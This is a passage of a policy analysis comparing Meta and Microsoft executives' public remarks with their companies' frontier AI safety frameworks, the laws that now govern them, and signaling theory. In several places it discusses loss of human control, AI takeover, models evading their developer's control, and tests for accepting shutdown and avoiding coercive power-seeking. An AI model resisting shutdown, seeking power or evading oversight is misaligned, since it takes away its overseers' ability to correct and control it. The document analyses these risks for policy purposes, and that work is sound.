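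Yank-Jacobs mainly compares Zuckerberg's words with his record. In 2018 Zuckerberg promised to police abuse on Facebook more actively, and by 2019 he was arguing that platforms took too much responsibility for what people could say. He now praises the wide distribution of AI, although Meta is one of five companies that own two-thirds of the world's computing power. These are good reasons to doubt how firmly he holds his views, but they don't show that his views conflict with Meta's framework.

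### Are the risks the same?

A person can think AI will never try to take over and still worry about what criminals might do with it, just as someone can believe a car will never decide to run people over and still want to keep drunk drivers off the road.

Most of what LeCun said does not contradict Meta's 2025 framework. Meta wrote there that its threat scenarios describe "how different actors might use a frontier AI model" to bring about a catastrophe, and all six outcomes were about cyberattacks, fraud and weapons. LeCun was mostly attacking the idea that a machine would want to dominate people, which Meta had not listed.

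The defence has a weak spot, because LeCun's "complete B.S." answered a broader question, whether AI might soon be powerful enough to threaten humanity. A biological weapon made with a model's help could threaten humanity without any AI takeover. His low opinion of language models also bears on misuse, since a model that understands little would be of little use to a weapon-maker. But his view is still compatible with the framework, because a model could have the doctoral-level knowledge of one speciality that Meta's scenarios require and still fall far short of general human intelligence.

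Since April 2026 this defence has been much harder for Meta's leaders to make. Version 2 includes loss of control. Meta also promises to publish a description of how each frontier model should behave, covering acceptance of being shut down and "lack of coercive power-seeking behavior", and then to test whether the model complies. A company that fully shared the confidence of LeCun, who had left by then, would have little reason to run that test.

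Microsoft's leaders could never have relied on this defence to the same extent. The first version of Microsoft's framework already tracked advanced autonomy, which doesn't depend on a human attacker. Microsoft added loss of human control, a separate risk, only in 2026, and listed it among the capabilities that "could emerge over the short-to-medium term". A Microsoft leader who now called the danger remote would be contradicting that list.

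### Promises and forecasts

A forecast gives the chance that something will happen, while a conditional promise commits someone to an action if it does. A ski resort can promise to close a slope when the avalanche risk reaches a certain level and also truthfully tell its guests that the slope is safe today.

Halting rules are conditional in this way. METR describes them as commitments to halt development if dangerous capabilities emerge before the appropriate mitigations. An executive who thinks the chance of that is one in three and another who thinks it is one in ten thousand can both sign the rule. The company breaks its promise only if a model crosses the threshold, the safeguards fail and the company continues development.

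Both companies avoided forecasts. Meta wrote in 2025 that the catastrophic outcomes it described "do not reflect current capabilities of our models", and noted that experts disagreed considerably about how and how soon AI would develop. Microsoft wrote that it was uncertain "which capabilities may emerge and when". Clegg's remark that the models of 2023 were "quite stupid" is consistent with these documents because it was about the models that existed then.

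In 2026, Meta changed one word of its disclaimer, so that the outcomes now "need not" reflect what its models can do. This leaves open the possibility that some of the outcomes do. Three months later, Meta could not rule out that Muse Spark 1.1 was high-risk before safeguards, which would have made the older wording hard to defend.

One reply is that nobody makes rules for an event they consider impossible. Meta's criteria support this, because an outcome had to be plausible to be listed. Meta also said it left out risks that "may not plausibly be presented by the technology we are actually building", which implies that its own technology might plausibly present the ones it kept.

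The reply works against anyone who calls the listed outcomes impossible, but not against someone who calls them unlikely. Suppose a leader thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that a model will help someone kill a million people. That leader can truthfully say that it almost certainly won't happen, but the expected toll is still 1,000 deaths, which is reason enough for strict precautions. The argument's second premise is therefore true if "could" means a small but serious possibility, but many of the dismissals then don't conflict with it.

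Such a leader would still mislead the public by mentioning the low probability of the harm but not its scale. Some of the statements can fairly be criticised for this lack of candour, but it does not make them inconsistent with the documents.

### Who speaks for the company?

People at a large company can disagree with each other without contradicting themselves. A policy team may write a framework that the chief executive finds overcautious, and a famous scientist may think writing one is misguided.

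Staff changes make it even harder to attribute a single opinion to Meta. Clegg and LeCun left and Wang arrived between the Seoul commitments and the second framework, so a remark by one of them and a document from another period may reflect the views of different groups.

This is a good defence of Meta with respect to LeCun, whose job was research, but a poor defence of Zuckerberg. The promises are Meta's, and he controls the company, so he could have had the framework changed or withdrawn if he thought it was wrong. The same is broadly true of Nadella, though he answers to a board he doesn't control.

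The frameworks also give senior people a direct part in applying the rules, so neither company can plausibly say that junior policy staff wrote its document without the leadership noticing. At Meta, Wang helps assign each model's risk level. At Microsoft, executive officers approve deployment, and the Chief Responsible AI Officer reviews every change to the company's practices under the framework before it takes effect.

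Disagreement within a company also matters because both frameworks leave the hardest decisions to judgement, such as whether a risk is "acceptable" or a safeguard "sufficient". An executive who finds a scenario far-fetched will probably want stronger evidence before halting a valuable model than one who is worried by it. A leader's dismissive remark can therefore be consistent with the framework and still be a reason to expect the company to apply it loosely.

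### What does it mean to reject "doom"?

Someone who complains about talk of doom may be rejecting a forecast that disaster is likely, a gloomy tone, or a policy that others defend by pointing to the danger. Rejecting any of these is not the same as denying that the danger exists.

Zuckerberg's complaint in August 2026 was about both tone and policy. Griffin and Wagner (2026), in *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI*, read his attack on the "extreme concentration of power" as a challenge to the vision of AI that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic promote. He was more explicit in September, when he declined to support a coordinated slowdown. In a post on X, he wrote that "trust and alignment are quickly becoming the most important capabilities" that distinguish one model from another (Zuckerberg, 2026).

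His opposition to a coordinated slowdown is consistent with Meta's framework. Under both versions, Meta decides by itself whether to halt a model, whatever its rivals do. An executive can believe in such a unilateral rule and still think a joint slowdown is unnecessary.

However, "doom" can mean so many things that this defence could reconcile almost any remark about it with the framework. Looking instead at what the leader says about the specific dangers on the company's list avoids this problem.

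### What would be a real contradiction?

A statement would contradict a framework if it met four conditions:

- The speaker controls the company's policy or helps to apply the framework.
- The version in question is in force when they speak.
- They are talking about a danger that the version covers.
- They either deny that the danger is possible or say that the company would carry on regardless.

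For example, Zuckerberg would have contradicted Meta's first framework if he had said in March 2025 that no AI model could ever help anyone make a biological weapon. Nadella would contradict Microsoft's framework if he said today that the company would never pause a model, regardless of test results.

Avoiding contradiction is a modest achievement, since a vaguely worded promise is hard to contradict. A company can also remove a contradiction by weakening the document instead of correcting the executive. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which predates Meta's and Microsoft's 2026 revisions, found that some companies' commitments appeared to have weakened over time "without clear justification".

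#### Meta: the framework of 7 April and the essay of 10 August 2026

Zuckerberg's essay doesn't contradict Meta's framework. It meets the first three conditions because he runs Meta, version 2 was in force, and he discusses cyberattacks, biological and chemical harm, and AI that stops serving humanity. But he doesn't deny that these dangers are possible or say that Meta would ignore its own limits. He describes one route to catastrophe, and in September he accepted that a company might pause development over safety concerns.

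Zuckerberg comes closest to contradicting Meta's framework on biology, where he suggests that developers adjust their strategy if "harmful examples emerge". The framework requires Meta to act much sooner, without waiting for anyone to be harmed. If tests suggest that a model is high-risk before safeguards are applied, Meta will not deploy it externally without "strong additional evidence" that the safeguards can withstand attack.

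Zuckerberg's statement is consistent with Meta's framework if he meant that developers should learn from incidents as well as test models in advance. He does say they should keep working to reduce the risk. If he meant that they should wait for an attack before tightening their safeguards, he was rejecting the framework's main idea, which is to set limits before anything goes wrong. His wording allows either reading.

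Zuckerberg's view that developers must pursue self-improving AI or fall behind is similarly in tension with the concern in version 2 about AI development that outpaces testing. Meta can do this research and keep its promise only if it is willing to slow down whenever its testers can't keep up.

#### Microsoft: the framework of February 2026 and Nadella's statement of September 2026

Compton (2026), in *Microsoft CEO says superintelligence must remain 'under human control'*, reports the position Nadella took on 13 September. According to Free Press Journal's *If The AI We Build Is Not Helping Humanity*, he was responding to Amodei's call for slower development and supported deliberate pacing and stronger safeguards. He said AI that is not under human control is not worth pursuing, which agrees with Microsoft's framework, where loss of control is one of the tracked capabilities.

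Nadella's statement is an easy case because he wasn't dismissing the danger. The harshest dismissal by anyone now leading Microsoft's AI work is Suleyman's "bonkers" remark about existential risk, but he made it 17 months before Microsoft published a framework. Suleyman's call to "accelerate" in November 2025 is a better candidate for a contradiction, since the framework's first version was in force by then. But the framework doesn't limit how fast Microsoft develops models whose risks it can control, and Suleyman mentioned the risks in the same interview.

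### When leaders are more worried than their rules

By the autumn of 2026, a critic could have said that Microsoft's leaders were describing a danger its framework didn't adequately address. *Microsoft AI CEO Agrees* (Duprey, 2026) reports that Suleyman cited a security breach as proof that the industry had lost control of its own technology. In November, Nadella said of alignment, "If it doesn't happen, we are in a world of hurt" (Constantin, 2026, *Satya Nadella at DealBook*). Yet Microsoft's framework still has no risk levels for loss of control. If its leaders think the danger is this serious, they have good reason to set a threshold before the next annual review.

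Nadella also called for an emergency brake on advanced AI in October. Bloomberg's *Microsoft CEO Nadella Calls for ‘Emergency Brake’ on Advanced AI* (2026) reports that he advised those who deploy such systems not to rely simply on assurances from the companies that make the models. Microsoft makes models too, and its framework lets its own staff decide on both deployment and outside testing, so by Nadella's standard its customers should want more than the framework offers.

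Wang has given the strongest warnings at Meta. In one that Giella reports, he doubts that people could control a superintelligence vastly smarter than them. Meta's framework sets no capability level at which the company would refuse to build a model regardless of its safeguards. But under section 3.3, Meta may continue developing a critical-risk model only if its safeguards work. If Wang believes what he wrote, he should expect no safeguard to work on such a superintelligence, and Meta would have to stop before building it.

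## How much of the documents can the law explain?

No law required Meta or Microsoft to have a safety framework when they published theirs in February 2025, so legal compliance can explain those first versions only if the companies were preparing for future laws. Compliance explains much more of the 2026 revisions. Microsoft says it revised its framework after new rules were completed, and Meta uses phrases from a California law that it never names.

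### The law in February 2025

In October 2023 President Biden ordered AI developers to report safety tests to the federal government if they trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The order did not require a framework, and President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, two weeks before Meta published its document.

California had come closer to requiring one. Its two legislative houses passed SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), on 28 and 29 August. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to write and publish a safety protocol and remain able to shut a model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September but, according to ArentFox Schiff's *California Enacts Comprehensive AI Safety Law*, recognised the need to protect the public from AI-related threats. He then convened a working group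 to design a new policy, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Lawyers at Meta and Microsoft could therefore expect a second attempt at legislation.

When Meta and Microsoft published their frameworks, the European Union's AI Act was already law, but its rules for general-purpose models did not apply until 2 August 2025. The Act requires providers of the most advanced models to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks", and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that it is unclear what that means in practice. A code of practice was to supply the details, and two drafts were already public. The experts writing it had asked for comments on the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* by 28 November 2024. Both drafts called for a written safety and security framework, so the companies knew roughly what Europe would want. But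 they did not know the exact terms, and the experts warned in the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) that "significant updates will likely occur".

These rules may have influenced one part of Microsoft's first version, which screened any model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. Biden's order and SB 1047 both use that figure. The match is weak evidence, because people in the industry also used the figure as shorthand for a very large model.

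Expected laws do not explain the timing well. When the companies published their frameworks, the European duties were six months away and California had no such duty in force, but the deadline the companies had accepted at Seoul fell that same month. California's legislature later acknowledged that the frameworks came first, writing in its findings for SB 53, which it passed in 2025, that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" them as "an industry best practice". New York's legislature used almost the same sentence. To a large extent, lawmakers took a practice that companies had begun and made it compulsory.

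### The laws that now apply

Two American states and the European Union have since adopted rules for frameworks of this kind.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Companies covered** | Developers of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The framework duty applies to those with revenue above $500 million. | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations |
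| **Framework** | Publish one and comply with it | The same, but "in detail" | Assess and mitigate systemic risks. Companies that sign the code must adopt a framework. |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| **Start** | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |

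Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a large developer has to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that covers ten subjects, including risk thresholds, mitigations, protection of model weights and the risks of using a model inside the company. A developer that breaks its own framework therefore breaks the law, whereas before 2026 it would mainly have risked its reputation.

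The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control.

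Only California's attorney general can sue for the penalty. Meta took in about $164 billion in 2024, which is $1 million in a little over three minutes. A fine of that size is unlikely to deter it, although a public lawsuit accusing it of ignoring its own safety rules might.

SB 53 also affects what executives can say. It forbids developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from their frontier models. The ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so an executive can still call a catastrophe unlikely. But if a chief executive said that a model posed no catastrophic risk when the company's own tests suggested otherwise, the state might have a case.

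New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act's duties do not apply until January. Most duties in the New York State Legislature's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* match California's. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident in New York, compared with 15 days in California. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services and help fund the office.

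New York's legislature passed a tougher version of the RAISE Act in June 2025. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* reports that the amendment cut the maximum penalties, which had been $10 million and $30 million. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the softening to pressure from the technology industry.

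Only the European penalties are large enough to matter to companies of this size. A penalty of 3% of Meta's 2024 revenue would be almost $5 billion. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the Commission can also demand information, get access to a model or order its recall. The Commission gained these powers only in August 2026, after both companies had revised their frameworks, but the date had long been known.

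The federal government has tried to weaken the state laws. On 11 December 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so the agencies would have to win in court or Congress would have to act. SB 53 itself provides that it does not apply where federal law overrides it. Microsoft still cited both state laws in its framework two months after the order, although New York's was not due to take effect for almost a year.

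### What the companies wanted from lawmakers

The European Commission published the final code of practice on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and companies that sign can show they comply with the AI Act by following the code. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) says this will give them less paperwork and more legal certainty. A company that refuses to sign must still obey the Act, but has to prove its compliance another way.

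On 18 July, Meta refused to sign the EU's AI Code of Practice. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). He objected that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and included measures that went far beyond the Act. He also said that Meta shared other businesses' concerns about "over-reach" (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Meta warns that EU code could stifle AI innovation*).

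Microsoft signed the EU's AI code of practice, as its president, Brad Smith, had said it probably would once it had read the documents. "Our goal is to find a way to be supportive," he said in Reuters' *Microsoft likely to sign EU AI code of practice, Meta rebuffs guidelines*, and he welcomed the chance to deal directly with the EU's AI Office. This was consistent with his 2023 plan for regulating AI, which also proposed that governments license developers of the most capable models.

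The two companies' positions were closer in the United States. In June 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that lobbyists for Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Google were urging the Senate to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. The ban would have blocked both state laws. The Senate removed the proposal from a budget bill on 1 July by 99 votes to 1.

Meta has also spent money on state elections. In August 2025 it set up a political committee to support Californian candidates who favour light regulation of AI, and in September it launched a national one, the American Technology Excellence Project. It planned to put tens of millions of dollars into each. Meta had opposed SB 1047 the year before, arguing that the bill would discourage companies from releasing open models, but it called SB 53 a positive step. The California State Assembly described SB 53 as "much narrower than its predecessor",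 and the bill's sponsors had narrowed it further by dropping compulsory audits.

Meta was thus willing to publish a framework and accept a law requiring one, but not to sign a code that would have given a regulator more say over the framework's contents. It may have objected mainly to outside control, or its lawyers may have found the code unclear, as Kaplan said.

### Microsoft's revision and the law

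In the change log of its February 2026 framework, Microsoft describes the revision as a "one year update following finalization of" the EU code, the RAISE Act and SB 53. It also gives reasons for some of the changes, several of them legal.

The law most clearly explains the choice of which models to screen. Microsoft now screens any model that falls under the frontier rules of "applicable laws", and names all three regimes as examples. Because the EU presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations, Microsoft's computing threshold has in effect fallen to a tenth of what it was in 2025. Microsoft also screens any model it retrains with more than a third of the computing power used for the original. The Commission uses the same fraction in its guidelines to decide when a company that alters someone else's model becomes legally responsible for it.

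The European code also explains the two new capabilities on Microsoft's list. It requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Microsoft already tracked the first two and added the others in 2026. Neither state law mentions manipulation, and Meta, which did not sign the code, has not added it.

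However, Microsoft seems to have done less than the code requires. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a signatory must define measurable risk levels for each of the four named risks, including at least one level that its models have not yet reached. It may use other kinds of criteria only for risks outside those four. Microsoft's public framework still has no such levels for loss of control or manipulation. Microsoft may have given the AI Office more detail, since signatories have to provide an unredacted copy. If it has not, the code explains why the framework lists the two risks, but it has not yet led Microsoft to set rules for handling them.

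The law led Microsoft to lower one of its standards. Microsoft now reviews its framework yearly instead of every six months, a change it says it made to "align with regulatory obligations". Both state laws and the EU code set a minimum of one review a year, so Microsoft could have kept its stricter promise. However, its 30-day limit for publishing important revisions is an improvement, and it matches SB 53 exactly.

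Microsoft does not attribute everything to the law. It says it stopped repeating its deeper tests every six months to match "emerging industry standards".

Microsoft kept one rule that fits SB 53 poorly. Its assessors consider how much a model adds to what is already available, including from open-weights models. SB 53 also excludes some public information, but only if people can get it "from a source other than a foundation model", and open-weights models are foundation models. Microsoft could therefore give a model a lower score because of a rival's product that would not count under SB 53's exclusion. This may be legal, since the law lets each company set its own thresholds, but a framework written only to comply with SB 53 would probably have left the rule out.

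### Meta's unnamed source

Meta names no law in its April 2026 framework, saying only that it may adapt some of its practices to "evolving regulatory requirements". But several passages are so close to SB 53 that they must be based on the statute or on something derived from it.

| Subject | SB 53 | Meta, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | More than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | At least 10^26 "integer or floating point operations", including the same later training |
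| The model's part in the harm | It will "materially contribute" | It is "a material factor" |
| Size of the harm | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage | For cyberattacks, "large-scale casualties or significant financial loss" |
| Use inside the company | Send the state a summary of any risk assessment, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and reports to the state | Send "relevant authorities" a summary "as appropriate" |
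| Reports by staff | An anonymous channel for reporting a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety", with monthly updates | An anonymous channel for reporting a danger described in the same words, with "regular updates" |

The passage on staff reports is the most revealing, because two people are unlikely to have chosen that phrase independently. Meta's section on drones and robots also describes a machine acting with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", the exact words SB 53 uses about cyberattacks and crimes.

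The law may also explain the biggest improvement in Meta's rules. Under the old "uniquely enable" test, a competitor's equally dangerous model could excuse Meta's. Under SB 53, a model only has to contribute materially to the harm, and a developer cannot excuse it by pointing to information available from another company's model. Meta's new test and its new baseline, a world without general-purpose AI, both bring its rules closer to that standard. Meta may have had other reasons for the change, since critics had already attacked the old test. But the change came three months after the law took effect, as one would expect if Meta made it to comply.

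Meta's version is vaguer than the statute wherever the statute has a number or a deadline. "Large-scale casualties" might mean 50 people or 50,000. If Meta's assessors had thousands of deaths in mind, they could overlook an attack that California would count as catastrophic, although the law would apply regardless of the framework's wording.

Meta also follows the European code, even though it refused to sign it. The code tells signatories to reassess their framework every 12 months, or sooner if they have "reasonable grounds to believe" that its adequacy or their adherence to it has been "materially undermined". Meta promises to update its framework under the same conditions, in nearly the same words. When it does so, it promises to consider the next 12 months, as the code also requires. It also promises to publish a specification of how each model should behave, which signatories must include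 in their reports to the AI Office.

The code may even explain the loosest phrase in Meta's new rules. The rules let Meta continue developing a critical-risk model at "acceptable levels" of risk, which they don't define. The code allows signatories to proceed only if they have determined that a model's systemic risks are "acceptable", but it requires them to set out and justify their criteria and add a safety margin. Meta seems to have adopted the word without these requirements.

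Meta has a practical reason to borrow from the code even though it rejected it. The company still has to show the Commission that it complies with the AI Act, and a framework that resembles the code would help. Kaplan objected to the code as a whole, so Meta could adopt the parts it liked without contradicting him.

### Does any law require a promise to halt?

Neither state law specifies what a company must do if its mitigations fail. SB 53 requires a company to describe its thresholds and mitigations, and how it reviews them when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. The RAISE Act forbids large developers to develop or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement, but a company can satisfy that rule by filing a form and paying its share of the office's costs.

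Lawmakers in both states had tried to go further. SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm, but Newsom vetoed it. The version of the RAISE Act that passed in June 2025 had a similar ban, which Hochul's amendment removed. Even these bans applied only to release or use, so a company could have kept training the model.

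The European code comes closest to an explicit rule for halting development. Its signatories "will only proceed with the development", sale or use of a model if they judge the risks acceptable. Otherwise they must first reduce the risks and assess the model again, and if necessary withhold or recall it. The company still decides what is acceptable, as it did under the Seoul commitments, but it must justify that decision in a report to a regulator that can impose fines.

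The code now commits Microsoft to something very like its own pause rule, which gives it a good reason to keep the rule. But Microsoft wrote the rule in February 2025, five months before the code was final and before it had signed anything in Europe. It could have published a framework that satisfied every American law then or since without promising to pause.

The law may have given Meta a reason to weaken its promise. Since January 2026, SB 53 has allowed California to penalise a large developer for breaking any part of its framework, including parts the law never required. A cautious lawyer would advise such a company to remove promises it did not have to make. Meta replaced "Stop" with "Develop with Mitigations" in its first revision after the law took effect, which is consistent with that advice.

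This account has two difficulties. Microsoft is subject to the same law but kept its pause rule word for word. And Meta left a strict condition on further development in section 3.3 of its framework, where the attorney general could enforce it as easily as anything in the table. A lawyer trying to free Meta from the duty to halt would have removed that condition too.

SB 53 may also have required Meta to explain the change. When a large developer makes a "material modification" to its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version with "a justification for that modification". Meta gave general reasons for its revision, such as covering more kinds of risk, but none for removing "Stop". It had to give one only if it had begun training a model above the 10^26 threshold by then and a general explanation does not satisfy the law. Only the attorney general could take the matter to court.

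## Are the documents signals, and to whom?

A company that never expects to build a dangerous model gives up little by promising to halt one, so the February 2025 frameworks don't show how worried Meta or Microsoft was. Their timing suggests that both companies published them partly for governments. A public promise can also bind a company that made it mainly for show, but so far Meta seems to have faced few consequences for rewriting its own.

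### Costly signals and cheap talk

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence asked how employers can find able workers when every applicant claims to be able. He showed that education can help employers do this even if it teaches nothing useful, as long as able people find it easier.

In his example, less able workers are worth 1 to an employer and more able workers are worth 2. Each unit of education costs a less able worker 1, in money and effort, and a more able worker half as much. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. Studying isn't worthwhile for a less able worker, who would spend 1.5 to earn an extra 1, but it is for a more able worker, who would spend only 0.75. Employers can then tell the two apart by their diplomas. If employers asked for only half a unit, everyone would get the diploma and employers could no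 longer use it to tell them apart.

A good signal therefore has to be harder to send for those who lack the quality it advertises than for those who have it, not just hard for everyone.

In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel studied messages that cost nothing to send, which economists now call cheap talk. They found that cheap talk can be informative when the speaker and the listener want similar things, but becomes vaguer as their interests diverge. In their main example, the speaker knows a number between 0 and 1 and always wants the listener to act as if it were higher by a fixed amount. If that amount is a quarter or more, the listener can learn nothing from what the speaker says. A company that tells a regulator it takes safety seriously has a similar problem, because it would want the regulator to believe this even if it were false.

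A promise to halt costs little to publish, but it is not quite cheap talk because keeping it could be expensive. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), the political scientist James Fearon describes two ways a government can show its resolve. It can mobilise troops, which costs money at once, or tie its hands with a public commitment, which harms it only if it later backs down. Meta and Microsoft tied their hands. How much we can learn from their promises depends on how likely they thought a halt was and how easily they could back down.

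### What the promise would cost a sceptic

Suppose a company's managers see a 1% chance that one of its models will ever reach the threshold at which it has promised to halt, and that a halt would cost $10 billion. If they intend to keep the promise, its expected cost is $100 million. Meta took in that much revenue in a little over five hours in 2024. If the promise brings in more than $100 million worth of goodwill from governments and customers, the company gains by publishing it, even though its managers think the danger is remote.

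The expected cost of the promise falls further if the company can back out. Suppose it could rewrite the rule just before it had to halt, at a cost of $500 million in bad publicity. Halting would cost more, so the managers would lose at most $500 million. With a 1% chance of reaching the threshold, the expected cost of the promise would be only $5 million. In general, the expected cost is the chance of reaching the threshold multiplied by the cost of halting or of backing out, whichever is smaller.

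Now suppose the managers of another company are worried and put the chance at 20%. If they would halt a dangerous model anyway, the promise costs them nothing extra. But if they expect to be tempted to continue and intend the promise to stop them, it costs them 20% of $10 billion, or $2 billion, which is twenty times what it costs sceptics who intend to keep theirs. Spence's diploma works as a signal because able workers can get it more easily. But a promise to halt can cost less for the company that doesn't believe in the danger, so a government that sees both companies sign can't tell which one is worried.

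Companies sometimes back out. Elon Musk's company xAI included specific capability thresholds in a draft of its framework. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, whose hacking abilities exceeded those thresholds, and in August it published a final framework without them, as *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* recounts. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. Meta removed the word "Stop" in April 2026. The reviewers did not assess Microsoft, whose pause rule is unchanged.

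A company reveals more when it accepts a cost that it must pay even if no model ever reaches the threshold. Suppose the two invented companies could each promise to let outsiders test every new model for a month before release. The delay would cost $300 million each time, and the promise would earn either company $200 million in goodwill. The sceptics think the tests are worth only $10 million to them, so they would lose $90 million by promising. The worried managers value the tests at $500 million and would gain $400 million, so only their company would make the promise.

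Real acts of this kind include giving an outside body a veto over releases, or holding back a finished product, as Zuckerberg says Meta did with Muse. Microsoft also pays for many reviews every year. Between July 2025 and June 2026, it supported more than 450 reviews of "Sensitive Uses" of AI and nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features. But most of these reviews probably concern everyday harms, since few products could contribute to a catastrophe. They are better evidence that Microsoft takes AI risk seriously in general than that its leaders worry about a catastrophe.

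### Who might the audience be?

The evidence that the documents are signals is strongest for governments as the audience, since both companies published in the month of the Seoul deadline and cited the commitments. The deadline was easy to ignore, though. Eight signatories had no framework, three of them Chinese, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). METR notes that two of the eight, IBM and Samsung, had published similar documents, so perhaps only six ignored the promise completely. Meta and Microsoft could probably have done the same, so they must have seen some benefit in publishing. One obvious benefit is good relations with governments, but the timing would be the same if they also wanted the rules for their own use.

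Customers are a plausible audience for Microsoft, which sells AI to businesses and public bodies. In the AI section of *Risk Factors*, part of its annual filing for the year to June 2025, Microsoft says that AI's risks "could affect its adoption, and therefore our business". Zuckerberg made a similar point in his September 2026 post about trust. But a customer choosing office software or a personal agent will usually care more about privacy and reliability than about whether the company would halt a future model. Customers therefore give both companies a reason to look responsible, but little reason to include a halting rule.

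In the same filing, Microsoft warns investors that problems with AI "may result in reputational or competitive harm or liability". Meta's annual report for 2024 has a similar warning about harmful content, bias, and problems with privacy and cybersecurity. These warnings reveal less than they seem to, because American law requires listed companies to disclose significant risks. Shareholders may sue a company that leaves one out, so lawyers tend to list nearly everything that could go wrong. Risk factors take up about 37 of the 96 pages in Meta's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its quarterly report for the start of 2026.

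The warnings show that both companies regard AI failures as a real financial danger, but not that anyone there expects mass deaths. Investors may dislike a promise to halt, since they would lose money if the company kept it. A framework could reassure them that the company manages its risks, but one that promised careful testing and left out the halt would probably reassure them just as well.

Current and future employees are harder to assess as an audience. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* cites studies in which companies responded to public ratings, particularly where their reputation affected hiring or their dealings with regulators. Some Meta employees also signed the 2026 appeal for a slower pace of automated AI development. This makes staff a likely audience today, but it doesn't show that either company had them in mind in February 2025.

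Rival companies are the remaining audience. Microsoft helped found the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Meta joined in May 2024, the month of the Seoul summit. By the time the Forum published its report on how frameworks are written, all six members had a framework. A member without one would have stood out, so members may have published theirs partly to keep up with the others.

In principle, a promise to halt could also reassure rivals that they can slow down without being overtaken by a reckless competitor, but only if they believe the promise. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers worry instead that each company will excuse itself from strict rules because its competitors don't follow them.

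### How outside reviewers rate the companies

Four groups have compared the companies in different ways. METR looked for nine elements, such as thresholds and conditions for halting, in twelve companies' frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by the French non-profit SaferAI, scores the same twelve companies' written commitments against 65 criteria drawn mostly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The Future of Life Institute asks a panel to grade companies' safety practices as a whole. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checks whether sixteen companies kept the promises they made to the US government, most of them in 2023.

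| Reviewers | What they judged | Date of the evidence | Meta | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Whether a framework has nine common elements | March 2025 | 8 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* | Strength of the written commitments | 2025 versions | 21% | 18% |
| Future of Life Institute | Safety practices overall | June 2026 | D+ | Not graded |
| Wang and colleagues | Public evidence of keeping the White House commitments | December 2024 | 66.7% | 73.3% |

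#### Ratings of the documents

Only four other companies matched Microsoft's full set of elements. Meta's framework lacked only a timetable for testing. Both companies were among the seven with conditions for halting development. But METR recorded only whether an element was present, so Meta got full credit for its halting rule even though the "uniquely enable" test made the rule hard to trigger.

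SaferAI's researchers judged the strength of companies' commitments, giving less credit for "we may" than for "we will". Meta came fourth of the twelve companies, and Microsoft's score was the median. Microsoft tied for last in identifying risks, with 7%, partly because it published no threat scenarios, but it scored 28% for its plans to reduce risks. Meta scored 27% for analysing and evaluating risks, one percentage point behind the leader, OpenAI, but only 15% for governance. These scores are for the first versions of both frameworks. The researchers expected low scores because they were comparing a very young field with industries that have managed risk for decades.

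Their results also suggest that Meta looked better on paper than in practice. Meta scored one point higher than Google DeepMind in them, but AI Lab Watch, a website that also considers what companies do, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The two scales aren't comparable, but the reversed order is what one would expect if Meta had written its framework mainly for show. However, a company that had sincerely adopted new rules and not yet put them fully into practice would look much the same.

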